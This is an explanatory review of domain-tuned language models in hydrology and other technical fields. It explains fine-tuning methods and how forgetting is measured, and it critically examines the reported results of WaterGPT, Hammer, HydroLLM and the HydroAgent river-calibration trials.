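# Specialisation versus generalisation in domain-tuned language models: evidence from hydrology and other technical fields

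## What domain tuning is and how its cost is measured

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, adding one of them to the passage, and repeating the process. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train these models on text about almost everything, so one model can both draft a letter and solve an equation. Domain tuning is further training on material from one field. It has been tried in medicine, law, finance and hydrology, the study of water in rivers, lakes and the ground. People in these fields hope it will give them better answers, but it may also damage the model's other abilities. A model tuned on spillway design, for example, might become worse at arithmetic or at following instructions.

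The base model is the model before domain training. It may be a raw model or one that its developer has already trained to chat.

### How training changes a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that it multiplies and adds to turn a passage into probabilities. Pretraining sets them. The developer starts from random values, runs an enormous body of text through the model, and after each batch shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The error measure, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: about 0.69 if that probability was a half, 0.11 if it was nine tenths. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, write one step of later training in the same way:

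new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss on the current batch rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Domain-tuning methods differ in how they compute L and which parameters they update.

Continued pretraining further trains a model to predict the next token, using textbooks, papers, laws and design standards. Nobody has to write questions or answers, so a team can use whatever raw text it can collect. WaterBERT, a model for mining the literature on water treatment, uses a similar method but learns to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. *Domain-Adaptive Pretraining Enhances Water Treatment Semantic Representation for Large-Scale Structured Literature Mining* (2026) starts WaterBERT from a model of scientific English because that takes less computing than training from scratch and preserves general linguistic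 knowledge.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. The SFT loss, as given in *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), counts only the answer's tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the preceding part of the correct answer. SFT teaches form as well as content. *HydroAgent* (2026) trained a small model to adjust the settings of a river simulation. It used 2,576 worked examples from OpenAI's GPT-5 to teach the model the syntax for running the simulator, the permitted range of each setting and a basic style of hydrological reasoning.

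In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts instead of from written answers. A program or a person scores each attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *HydroAgent* used RL after SFT and updated all the model's weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts which numbers training changes, and a team can combine it with any of these methods. The original weights stay fixed. For a large weight matrix W, the team trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many, which is why LoRA fits on modest hardware. Removing BA restores the base model exactly. While BA is in place, though, the model uses the sum to compute every answer, so LoRA can still disturb old abilities.

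### Why water agencies want their own model

Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested 16 general models on 4,000 Chinese exam-style questions. The ten large commercial models averaged 0.83 on power systems and 0.79 on hydraulics, but only 0.70 on industry standards, the rulebooks that engineers must follow and that authorities keep revising. Their lead over the six small models was also smallest on standards, at 0.09, compared with 0.23 in hydraulics. Hu and colleagues conclude that a bigger model cannot make up for texts missing from its training, and they recommend domain tuning for specialised terms and codified rules. That reading is plausible, though the two groups differ in who built them and what data they were trained on, as well as in size.

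Privacy, like cost, can be a reason to tune a small model. Organisations with sensitive records may have to run a model on their own machines, which often have room for only a small one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) presents tuning as a solution because it makes the small model competitive within a narrow range of work, and LoRA allows the training to be done on site too.

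Governments and water companies are acting on these reasons. In August 2026 China's Ministry of Water Resources announced that Shangshan, a water model from its own information centre, had cleared the country's filing procedure for generative AI services, the first in the water sector to do so. *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (China Daily, 2026) reports that national and Beijing internet authorities carried out the review, and that staff already use Shangshan to control floods, monitor rivers and reservoirs, and run water projects. The procedure applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and 1,245 services had completed it by the end of October, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the national internet regulator. The clearance is good evidence that people want such models, but it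 doesn't show how well they work, and the ministry published no accuracy scores with its announcement.

杨 and 罗 (2026) report in *全省首批+行业唯一 江西水投集团自主研发的江河大模型通过备案* that another model, Jianghe, cleared the same procedure as Shangshan in November. It belongs to a state-owned water company in Jiangxi province and was already in use in irrigation districts. In the same month, the operator of the canals that carry water from southern to northern China released a second version of its model, Tianhe. According to Xinhua's *China's mega water diversion project upgrades its "smart brain"* (2026), Tianhe cut rainfall and river-level assessments from hours to minutes.

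### Forgetting

Forgetting is a fall in performance on tasks the base model could do, caused by later training. Researchers modelling human memory with small neural networks drew attention to it in the late 1980s. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the best-known experiment, by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a network on the 17 sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, then trained it on the sums that involve a two. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten and to zero after 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first, but gradually.

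French traces the collapse to the network's use of a single set of weights for everything it does. Sharing weights makes networks useful because it lets them generalise from one case to the next, but it also means that training on one task changes the response to all the others. The update rule above does nothing to prevent this. A batch of text on dam inspection produces a ∇L that lowers the loss on dam inspection, but because the batch contains no algebra, ∇L doesn't reflect how the new weights will affect algebra. Li and colleagues add a cause specific to SFT. If the answers in the training set differ sharply in style and format from what the model would naturally produce, the weights must change a lot to fit them, even where the facts are familiar.

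How far this old result applies to modern models has to be measured. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn one thing after another the way people do, but the effects measured in language models look milder. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared the coding and mathematics versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with the general models they were built from. They found low to moderate forgetting across subjects, heavier in the mathematics versions, but no subject's score fell to zero. The severity varies a good deal between training runs, probably partly because of differences in the learning rate and in how unfamiliar the texts are.

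A wrong answer after tuning does not prove that the information has gone. French describes early networks that seemed to have lost everything but relearned it very quickly, though later work showed that not all forgetting was so shallow. Harmon and colleagues saw something similar in the coding models, which might answer a question about a US president and then continue into program code, making the answer hard to extract. Showing the model a few examples in the prompt eased the problem. Either way, the user doesn't get a usable answer, but the failure is probably easier to repair if the knowledge is still there.

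### Domain change and general change

Two subtractions give the basic measure. The domain change is the tuned model's score minus the base model's score on a domain benchmark, a fixed test of the field. The general change is the same subtraction on a general benchmark, a fixed test of something outside the field. Four general benchmarks recur in the literature:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in English from 57 subjects and tests broad knowledge, with some reasoning.
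- C-Eval does the same job in Chinese, with 13,948 multiple-choice questions from 52 disciplines, according to *WaterGPT* (2024), a paper on an early hydrology model.
- GSM8K consists of school word problems and tests arithmetic over several steps.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and tests whether the model obeys them.

In an invented example, a base model scores 62% on a hydrology exam and 70% on a general benchmark, while its tuned version scores 78% and 64%. The domain score rises by 16 points and the general score falls by 6. Adding these changes to report a net gain of 10 would be meaningless.

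A point can represent different amounts of ability on different tests. Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. On a four-option test, a model that scores *a* then knows (4*a* − 1)/3 of the answers. The fall from 70% to 64% becomes a fall from 60% to 52%, which is eight points instead of six. On a test with free answers, where guessing rarely succeeds, a six-point fall would stay close to six points after correction.

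The sum also leaves out how the model will be used. If nine in ten of an office's questions resemble the hydrology exam and the rest resemble the general benchmark, the tuned model answers about 13.8 more questions per hundred correctly. If only two in ten concern hydrology, it answers 1.6 fewer correctly. Many jobs also need both abilities. Suppose a task requires one piece of field knowledge and one general step, and success on each is independent. Tuning then raises the chance of completing the task from 43% to 50%. If the task has three general steps, tuning lowers the chance from about 21% to 20%, despite the model's much better exam score.

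The general change is not one number either. Prashant and colleagues taught two small models the biographies of 200 invented authors. With ordinary SFT both learned them about equally well, and the average loss over four general benchmarks was also close. On the individual tests they look quite different:

| Change after SFT, in points | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions on the invented authors | +30.0 | +30.5 |
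| MMLU | −19.6 | −3.6 |
| IFEval | −9.4 | −21.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | −7.3 | −10.4 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Average of the four general tests | −9.6 | −9.0 |

Someone who tested Llama only on MMLU would have called the damage slight. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their three small models, where MMLU scores hardly changed after domain SFT but IFEval scores fell. Although a single general benchmark can reveal harm, a stable score on it does not rule out harm elsewhere.

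Even within one benchmark, the general change is the share of answers gained minus the share lost. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and compared its answers to the same questions from four unrelated tests before and after training. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so the general change was +0.05 points, which looks like no effect. Harmon and colleagues object to offsetting losses with gains in this way because facts are not interchangeable, and knowing one president does not make up for forgetting another. Some of the changes are due to luck. In the invented case above, guessing alone would turn about 3.6 answers in every hundred from right to wrong on a four-option test. Still, few hydrology papers report more than total scores, and from totals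 alone, a general change of −6 points shows only that at least six answers in a hundred were lost, and probably more.

### Three comparisons

A tuned model's score has to be compared with another score, and papers in this field use three different comparisons, each of which measures something different. Suppose that in the invented case another general model of the same size scores 75% on the hydrology exam and a frontier model, one of the strongest general-purpose models of the day, scores 85%. The tuned model, at 78%, is 16 points ahead of its own base, three ahead of the model of the same size and seven behind the frontier model.

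Only comparing the tuned model with its base isolates the effect of the training, because the two models are otherwise the same. This comparison therefore measures the change in both domain and general performance. It can still overstate the benefit of domain tuning if the base is a raw model. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain from teaching a raw model to follow instructions to better use of what it already knew. A domain team that starts from a raw model will get that gain along with any from the field texts.

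Comparing a tuned model with a general model of equal size is useful to a buyer limited by hardware. But the two models usually differ in age, maker and original training data as well as in tuning. A new general model can outperform an older tuned one without extra training on hydrology texts, and a tuned model can score higher because its base model was already better than the general one.

For anyone free to send data to an outside company, the relevant comparison is with a frontier model. In Hu and colleagues' tests, for example, small models scored between 0.41 and 0.68 and large commercial models between 0.74 and 0.80. A small model scoring 0.60 could gain 14 points from tuning, an excellent domain change, and still only match the weakest of the commercial models. This comparison also goes out of date fastest, because frontier models are replaced every few months.

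Published papers often report these comparisons side by side. *Hammer* (Yu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 68.8% to 84.9% over its baseline and, separately, a lead over mainstream general models. *WaterGPT* reports that its model scored 17.83 points above GPT-4 on a hydrology test and about eight points below its own base model on C-Eval. Weighing the eight-point loss against the 17.83-point lead would mix two baselines, because the domain change for WaterGPT is its gain over the base model on the hydrology test.

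## Hydrology models scored before and after training

WaterGPT scored 16.91 points higher than its base model on the study's hydrology test. A team from Xidian University and two water organisations in Shaanxi province published the model in October 2024, when models were usually compared with GPT-4. All the models in *WaterGPT* are now old, but the study is still useful because the team scored its models on both a hydrology test and a general test, before and after training.

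### WaterGPT's training and scores

The final model started as Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba with seven billion weights, and went through two stages of training. For continued pretraining, the team collected about 1.1 billion tokens about water and mixed them with an equal amount of Wikipedia text. The sources on water were hydrology dictionaries, legal codes, papers in Chinese and English, online encyclopaedias, program code and the water-related entries of a large Chinese knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things).

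The SFT data included about 100,000 single questions with answers and 3,000 longer dialogues, most of them written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the water corpus. Some questions ask for facts, while others set a task and require an answer in a fixed format. The data also includes "negative samples", which are prompts containing a model's wrong or unclear answer, marked as wrong, with the correct answer as the target. People from the water industry compiled another thousand question-answer pairs by hand from professional exams, and the GPT models used those as a pattern for working through 20,000 more exam questions.

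The hydrology test, EvalWater, has 10,202 multiple-choice questions in 21 categories. C-Eval served as the general test. The team also tuned three other chat models, using SFT with LoRA and no continued pretraining:

| Base model | Training | EvalWater before | EvalWater after | C-Eval before | C-Eval after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGLM3-6B | SFT, LoRA | 57.89 | 64.09 | 61.74 | 56.02 |
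| InternLM2-7B | SFT, LoRA | 58.47 | 69.55 | 60.70 | 55.87 |
| Qwen-7B | SFT, LoRA | 62.05 | 69.65 | 59.86 | 54.96 |
| Qwen2-7B (became WaterGPT) | Continued pretraining and SFT, all weights | 66.18 | 83.09 | 76.31 | 68.05 |

After training, all four models scored higher on hydrology and lower on C-Eval. Chance variation in the test questions explains very little of these changes, because a score near 70% on 10,000 questions has a sampling error of only about half a percentage point.

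WaterGPT lost the most on C-Eval, 8.26 points, while the others lost between 4.8 and 5.7. Its base model, Qwen2, also started with a higher score, so heavier training may not be the only reason. C-Eval's questions have four options, so the scores can be corrected for guessing with Harmon and colleagues' formula. Qwen2's corrected score was 68% before training and 57% after, a relative loss of about 16%. The relative loss was also 16% for ChatGLM3, and 14% for both InternLM2 and Qwen. The correction is crude, but it suggests that all four models lost a similar share of their general knowledge in training, although WaterGPT learned far more hydrology than the others.

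WaterGPT beat GPT-4-turbo, the version of GPT-4 tested, by 17.83 points on EvalWater. GPT-4-turbo scored 65.26, and Qwen2 was already 0.92 points ahead of it before the team trained it. The rest of the lead came from the training. On C-Eval, Qwen2 was 7.6 points ahead of GPT-4-turbo before training and slightly behind afterwards. WaterGPT's win over GPT-4 is less surprising than it sounds, because a small open model could already match GPT-4-turbo on Chinese exam questions without any tuning.

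In discussing these results, the team reports the eight-point fall on C-Eval, then immediately concludes that training "significantly enhanced the model's general capabilities and specialized domain expertise". The claim about general capabilities contradicts the team's own data, in which every tuned model scored lower on C-Eval than its base. The sentence may just be careless, since the introduction and conclusion correctly describe a loss of about eight points, but a reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that training caused no forgetting.

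WaterGPT's results within hydrology also varied widely by subject. It scored 91.92 on reservoirs and water conservancy but only 72.00 on hydropower and 68.52 on local water conservancy. The team attributes the high score to good coverage in the training data and the low ones to difficult subjects that need more data. WaterGPT was weakest on local facts, which a regional water office might particularly want from its own model.

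### Training time and learning rate

Before the full runs, the team tested how long to train the model. It trained on 5,000 random examples from the SFT data for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch it tested the model on C-Eval, on hydrology questions that five general models had all answered correctly, and on harder ones that three small models had all got wrong. Progress on the hard questions slowed after the fifth or sixth epoch. From the eighth, the model got many more of the easy questions wrong and its C-Eval score dropped markedly. The team therefore used six epochs in its later runs.

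Choosing questions this way exaggerates both trends a little. The model starts with all the easy questions right and all the hard ones wrong, so its score can only fall on the easy set and rise on the hard set, even if it is guessing. But that wouldn't make the losses grow suddenly at the eighth epoch, and the C-Eval questions weren't chosen this way. A more serious problem is that the team describes the easy and hard sets as parts of EvalWater in one place and as parts of the SFT data in another. If the questions came from the SFT data, some of the gain on the hard set may have been memorisation.

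It's also unclear whether a limit found on 5,000 examples holds for 100,000. By the eighth epoch of the small trial, the model had processed 40,000 examples, counting repeats. Six epochs on the full set come to about 618,000, roughly 15 times as many. If forgetting depends on the total amount of updating, the full runs went far beyond the point where damage appeared in the trial. If it depends more on repeating the same examples, six epochs may have been a sensible limit. The trial used only one sample size, so its results can't be used to tell which explanation is right. C-Eval scores still fell in the full runs, so stopping at six epochs did not prevent forgetting.

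Raising the learning rate improved the models' performance on hydrology but significantly reduced their general ability, so the team chose a low rate of 0.00005. One would expect a higher rate to have these effects, but the team gives no scores for the rates it rejected, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

A comparison of training methods on Qwen-7B includes numerical results. It tested ordinary LoRA against two variants, DoRA and LoRA+. DoRA splits each original weight matrix into a size and a direction and adjusts them separately. LoRA+ gives LoRA's two small matrices, A and B, different learning rates, usually a higher one for B.

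| Training of Qwen-7B | EvalWater | C-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.05 | 59.86 |
| SFT with LoRA | 69.65 | 54.96 |
| SFT with DoRA | 70.17 | 55.45 |
| SFT with LoRA+ | 70.14 | 50.80 |
| Continued pretraining on the water corpus, then SFT, both with LoRA | 69.06 | 55.14 |

The three SFT methods scored within about half a point of each other on hydrology. But the model's C-Eval score fell nine points with LoRA+, about twice as much as with either of the others, which fits the team's remark about learning rates. The team concludes that DoRA beat LoRA on both tests, but its leads were only 0.52 and 0.49 points, and another run could easily reverse them.

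The bottom row is perhaps the most surprising, since over a billion tokens of continued pretraining made almost no difference to either score. The question-answer pairs, which the GPT models wrote largely from the same corpus, may already have taught most of what EvalWater tests. LoRA may also have had too little capacity to store so much text. The team used an inner dimension of 8 for SFT, which leaves very few trainable parameters. Mixing Wikipedia into the pretraining text moved the scores by less than two points.

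The Qwen-7B versions gained at most 8.64 points on EvalWater, about half of WaterGPT's gain. WaterGPT had a newer base model, Qwen2, and the team trained all its weights instead of using LoRA. Either could explain the difference. The study doesn't include a LoRA version of Qwen2 or a fully trained Qwen-7B, which would have helped separate these explanations. Full training seems more likely to be the main cause, because training on the pretraining text with LoRA helped so little, but this is a guess from one row of a table.

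### Answers that are not multiple choice

The team also asked for written answers to 100 short questions and had GPT-4-turbo mark them out of ten. WaterGPT averaged 8.76 for completeness, 9.39 for truthfulness and 9.18 for logic. It outscored GPT-4-turbo's own answers 68% of the time for completeness and 58% for truthfulness, but only 39% for logic. The logic result may be a faint sign that GPT-4-turbo still reasoned better about water, although ties could account for some of the gap.

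These results may be unreliable. GPT-4 helped to write WaterGPT's training answers, so GPT-4-turbo may have rated WaterGPT higher because its style was similar to GPT-4's. The percentages 68.42, 57.89 and 39.47 also can't come from 100 questions, which would give whole numbers. All three fit 38 or 76 questions, so the count probably excludes some answers without explanation.

In another trial, WaterGPT ran inside a system that let it write code and call tools, for instance to measure the area of a lake in satellite images. It completed 96% of 48 simple tasks and 90% of 60 tasks that needed several tools, the best overall result among the models compared. This suggests that tuning had not badly damaged its ability to plan or follow instructions. However, part of this performance comes from the system, which divides each task among several copies of the model in different roles, such as programmer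 and debugger, so the completion rates do not measure the effect of tuning alone.

### Larger models and small datasets

WaterGPT's team worked with models of six or seven billion weights. In *Towards HydroLLM*, Kizilkaya, Sermet and Demir (2025), of the University of Iowa and Tulane University, studied the effect of model size. They compiled about 8,800 hydrology questions and answers, each with a supporting passage from a textbook or scientific article. The questions are multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank or open-ended. They then used LoRA to tune several models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights.

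For scoring they used accuracy and cosine similarity. The latter is a way of marking an answer that can be worded in many ways. A program turns the model's answer and the reference answer into lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, that represent their meaning, and calculates

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A good paraphrase scores high, but a wrong answer can too. For example, "The gate raises the water level" and "the gate lowers the water level" may get a high score because they are about the same thing and share nearly every word.

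A DeepSeek variant of Meta's Llama with eight billion weights did best overall. The smallest model did poorly, and the 32-billion-weight model overfitted, matching its training examples so closely that it handled new questions less well. Kizilkaya and colleagues conclude that a bigger model is not always better and that its size should suit the amount of training data. The way LoRA works gives some support to this, because at the same inner dimension, a model with larger or more numerous matrices has more trainable numbers and so more capacity to memorise the same 8,800 pairs.

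However, this conclusion may be too broad, because the models differed in type as well as size, and a team can often reduce overfitting by stopping training earlier or lowering the learning rate. The result shows that one training recipe failed on a 32-billion-weight model, but it doesn't establish that such a model is too large for the data. Large models also tend to score higher before tuning. Among the untuned models that Hu and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 scored 65.3% with 32 billion weights and 55.1% with seven billion. For an office that can run either size, the useful comparison is between a tuned small model and an untuned large one, which a ranking of tuned models doesn't include.

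Too much training can cause both overfitting and forgetting, but accuracy and cosine similarity on hydrology tasks can detect only overfitting. The eight-billion-parameter model might have had the best hydrology scores and still become much worse at other tasks.

*Toward HydroLLM* (2025), a similarly titled paper from the University of Iowa, introduces a benchmark built from textbooks and research articles, with the same four question formats as *Towards HydroLLM*. A model tuned on the 8,800 pairs has already practised these formats. If it then scored higher on the benchmark, some of the gain would come from knowing how to answer a fill-in-the-blank question, which is of little use to a hydrologist.

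A smaller project reports measures that are only distantly related to specialist or general ability. Ejokhan's *Hydro Expert LLM* describes an adapter for Mistral-7B trained on 41,958 question-answer pairs, which a program generated from 29,654 scientific papers. It uses QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the fixed original weights. The loss fell from 2.176 to 1.232, so the typical probability of the right next token rose from about 11% to 29%. Token accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top choice was right, rose from 59.7% to 70.4%.

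These changes are real, but both metrics measure how well the model predicts the wording of the reference answers, and a model can improve on them just by learning that those answers are short and technical. Ejokhan also reports that average response time fell from 18.5 to 6.7 seconds. LoRA does not make a model produce tokens faster, so the drop probably comes from shorter answers. Shorter answers may well suit experts better, but someone has to check that they are correct.

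### Hammer and the claim of restored ability

By 2026, hydrology teams were trying to repair forgetting. In May of that year, Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University presented Hammer at a European Geosciences Union meeting, under a title that included "Balancing Domain Expertise and General Intelligence". They worked with the AI company Zhipu and a data company that serves hydropower on the Dadu River. They used textbooks, papers, laws and industry standards for continued pretraining and SFT, then merged models to recover lost abilities.

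Hammer's domain score rose from 68.8% to 84.9%, a gain very close to WaterGPT's, although the teams trained different models more than a year apart. Training roughly halved the share of wrong answers in both cases, from 33.8% to 16.9% for WaterGPT and from 31.2% to 15.1% for Hammer. The similar results make it more likely that domain tuning raises hydrology exam scores by a useful amount. They are weaker support than two independent tests of the same model would be, because each team was reporting on its own best model.

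Yu and colleagues report that merging "restores general capabilities to near-original levels", but they give no scores for this and don't name the benchmarks. Merging could only restore general ability if the earlier training had damaged it, so Hammer appears to be another case of forgetting, followed by a repair. "Near-original" could mean one point below the base model or five. Teams may also judge such losses differently. WaterGPT's team described its own loss as "only about eight percentage points", which another team might have called serious.

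The Hammer abstract also doesn't name the base model or the hydrology test, but Hammer is probably a GLM model, and its test was probably Hydro-SE Bench or something like it. Many of the people behind Hammer also built Hydro-SE Bench, the 4,000-question set that Hu and colleagues used, and Zhipu took part in that project too. Zhipu's GLM-4-32B scored 67.9% on Hydro-SE Bench without tuning, close to Hammer's starting score. Tsinghua University has also announced a hydropower model called Hanmo, built on GLM, with a project team that included Zhao Jianshi, Xu Bin and Luo Wei, who all co-wrote the Hammer abstract.

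If that is right, Hammer's 84.9% would be 5.3 points higher than the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the best general model in the December 2025 results. That lead would be consistent with Hammer's reported advantage over mainstream general models, but much smaller than its 16.1-point gain over its base model.

It would also mean that largely the same group had written the test and trained the model, using the same kinds of documents. This is legitimate, since an engineer's assistant ought to know the standards and a test of the standards has to be based on them. But if a question and a training passage share a source, a correct answer may show that the model remembers the passage, and it is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar dam. Yu and colleagues say that their method carries over to other base models, which would be valuable to agencies that want to keep up with new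 releases, but they give no figures for that either.

### Gaps in the teams' reports

Scores from before and after training can't show which part of the training caused a change. That takes more runs, and repeated runs also show how much scores vary by chance. WaterGPT's main results are single scores with no range. The missing range hardly matters for a gain of 17 points, but without it the ranking of LoRA and DoRA is close to meaningless.

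WaterGPT's team used C-Eval and hydrology test questions to choose the number of epochs and the training method, then used the same tests for its final scores. This tends to favour whichever version scored well by chance. It is cleaner to make all choices on one set of questions and keep another set for the final scores.

Overlap between training and test questions could have a larger effect. WaterGPT's SFT data and EvalWater both drew on online exams, material compiled by water professionals and questions written by GPT-4. The paper describes no search for duplicates or close paraphrases. Some of the 16.91 points may therefore come from questions the model had already seen in the same or similar form, and estimating how many would require comparing the two sets.

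The evaluation of general ability has different gaps. C-Eval tests knowledge in Chinese through multiple-choice questions, whereas WaterGPT is meant to hold conversations and work in both Chinese and English. The team did not separately test English, arithmetic or instruction-following. Prashant and colleagues found that the same training can affect such abilities very differently, so users could notice more or less damage than the eight-point loss suggests. The team also does not list which answers changed. Such a list would show whether WaterGPT had lost knowledge of, say, law or physics, and how much general knowledge it had gained from the Wikipedia text to offset the losses.

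Outsiders could fill some of these gaps without training a model. Hydro-SE Bench is public, and its licence lets anyone use it. Anyone with access to WaterGPT, Hammer and their base models could test them all on its 4,000 questions, add a few general tests, and publish the individual answers.

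## Trials on working tasks: calibrating a river model and planning repairs

A model that does well in a hydrology exam may still be poor at hydrology work, which can take dozens of steps. *HydroAgent*, released in May 2026, tests language models on one such job, adjusting a river simulator until it reproduces the flows that a gauge recorded. The results can be checked against the recorded flows, so nobody has to write questions or mark essays.

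### Calibrating a river simulator

The simulator, CREST, calculates river flow from rainfall, and US National Weather Service forecasters use it when they issue flash-flood warnings. It divides a river basin into grid cells. For every hour, it works out how much of the rain in each cell runs off hard surfaces, soaks into the soil or evaporates, then moves the water downhill and along the channels. Thirteen parameters control these processes. One scales how much water the soil can hold, another sets the share of ground that water can't soak into, and several control how fast water travels. The trials kept two of the 13 fixed.

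Calibration means choosing the parameter values. A hydrologist sets them, runs the simulator, compares the simulated and recorded flow, decides which process is wrong and tries again. This takes hours to days for each gauge, and lessons from one basin only partly apply to the next.

The usual score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed flow − simulated flow)² / Σ(observed flow − mean observed flow)²

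Suppose a gauge records flows of 10, 20, 60 and 30 cubic metres per second in four successive hours. The mean is 30, so the denominator in the NSE is 400 + 100 + 900 + 0 = 1,400. A simulation that gives 12, 25, 50 and 33 has squared errors of 4, 25, 100 and 9, which total 138, so its NSE is 1 − 138/1,400, or about 0.90. Another simulation gives 10, 20, 30 and 60, reaching the correct peak one hour late. Its squared errors total 1,800, so its NSE is −0.29.

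A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that gives the mean flow every hour scores 0. The late flood therefore scores worse than a simulation with no flood at all. NSE has no lower limit, so one very bad result can dominate an average. *HydroAgent* uses a common scale on which scores up to 0.50 are unsatisfactory, above 0.50 satisfactory, above 0.70 good and above 0.85 very good.

### Nine frontier models

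The team first tested nine frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all in service in April 2026. Each model worked in a Linux terminal with rainfall and flow data, a list of parameters with their permitted ranges, and a target score. It had 20 rounds at each of four US gauges and could run up to ten simulations per round. The team repeated every trial four times. These are the scores for gauge 02338660, on a small river in Georgia:

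| Model | Best NSE | Rounds used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.754 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.749 | 20 |
| Gemini 3-flash | 0.729 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.667 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1-pro | 0.627 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-pro | 0.613 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5-pro | 0.250 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.159 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | −0.189 | 3 |

An experienced hydrologist, helped by a program that samples likely parameter values, reached 0.85. Opus 4.7 was the only frontier model to match the hydrologist at any gauge, and it did so only at the one with the largest basin.

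The abstract describes −0.16 and 0.75 as the lowest and highest mean scores across the four gauges. These are almost certainly the scores for the Georgia gauge alone, because the main text gives the same figures for that gauge. The lower figure is wrong even for Georgia, where GPT-5 scored −0.19. The conclusion makes the same error, giving 0.65 to 0.75 as a four-gauge mean. The paper shows the frontier models' results at the other three gauges only as bars in a chart, so it contains no correct four-gauge mean for them to compare with HydroAgent's.

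The language models failed in three ways. Several stopped early, with most of their rounds left and clear room to improve the fit. Weaker models proposed impossible values, such as a negative share of impervious ground. Even the best sometimes identified the fault correctly but changed the wrong parameter. For example, a model might report that the simulated river fell at the wrong speed after a flood, which depends mainly on soil storage and leakage, and then adjust a parameter for channel flow.

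The team concludes that frontier models lack grounding in the domain, and that size is not the problem. The third failure supports this, but stopping early may have nothing to do with hydrology. An easy check would be to tell the models to use all 20 rounds, or to restart them whenever they stop, but the paper reports no such trial.

### Training HydroAgent

HydroAgent started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open chat model with four billion weights. The 2,576 SFT examples from GPT-5 came from 73 calibration runs. The runs covered 29 US gauges, none of them among the four test gauges, and the team dropped any run that didn't end with an NSE above 0.6.

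The paper calls these examples from GPT-5 "expert calibration trajectories", but GPT-5 had the lowest score of the nine frontier models at the Georgia gauge and did not score above zero at any of the four gauges. The filter removed its worst runs, so the remaining ones may still have been reasonable examples of the basic procedure.

In the second stage the team used RL at ten other gauges. For each prompt the model made eight attempts, each with up to 50 calls to the simulator's tools. The training program then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

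advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage became more likely and the others less likely. CREST suits this method because one simulation takes seconds to minutes, and the program can calculate a score without a human judge.

Most of the reward was the best NSE of the attempt, but the team also rewarded persistence. At the end of an attempt, it added 0.02 for every evaluation and 0.10 for every improvement after the first. An attempt that reached 0.60 after ten evaluations, three of which beat the previous best, would receive 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 1.00, compared with 0.62 for one that reached 0.60 on its first evaluation and then stopped. The team also added 0.5 for beating the gauge's target score and subtracted 0.5 whenever the model failed to produce a valid tool call.

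### Results at four gauges

| Gauge | Basin (km²) | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 02338660, Georgia | 329 | 0.65 | −17.53 | 0.68 |
| 01403060, New Jersey | 2,033 | −0.15 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 07144100, Kansas | 3,209 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 06279500, Wyoming | 40,792 | −1.41 | −2.27 | −0.84 |
| Mean | | −0.14 | −4.79 | 0.22 |

SFT alone made the model worse at three gauges and better in New Jersey. The base model ran 13 to 16 simulations at each gauge, used all 50 of its turns and made one malformed tool call in total. After SFT, it ran one to four simulations, stopped after 11 to 16 turns and made four malformed calls at every gauge. In effect, it guessed once or twice and accepted the result, which happened to be good in New Jersey but was very poor in Georgia.

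This is forgetting in the sense used so far, but the specialist job itself required the lost abilities. The base model could keep working on a long task and write valid tool calls, and SFT on domain material damaged both abilities. An exam on CREST's parameters might not have revealed any of the damage, since the SFT model may well have scored higher than the base model.

The team blames the SFT objective, which teaches a model to reproduce the teacher's final values without the trial and error that led to them. The choice of teacher may have contributed, since GPT-5 stopped after three rounds in Georgia and a student trained to imitate it could have learned to do the same. Cutting the runs into short pieces might also have hidden how long a good calibration takes.

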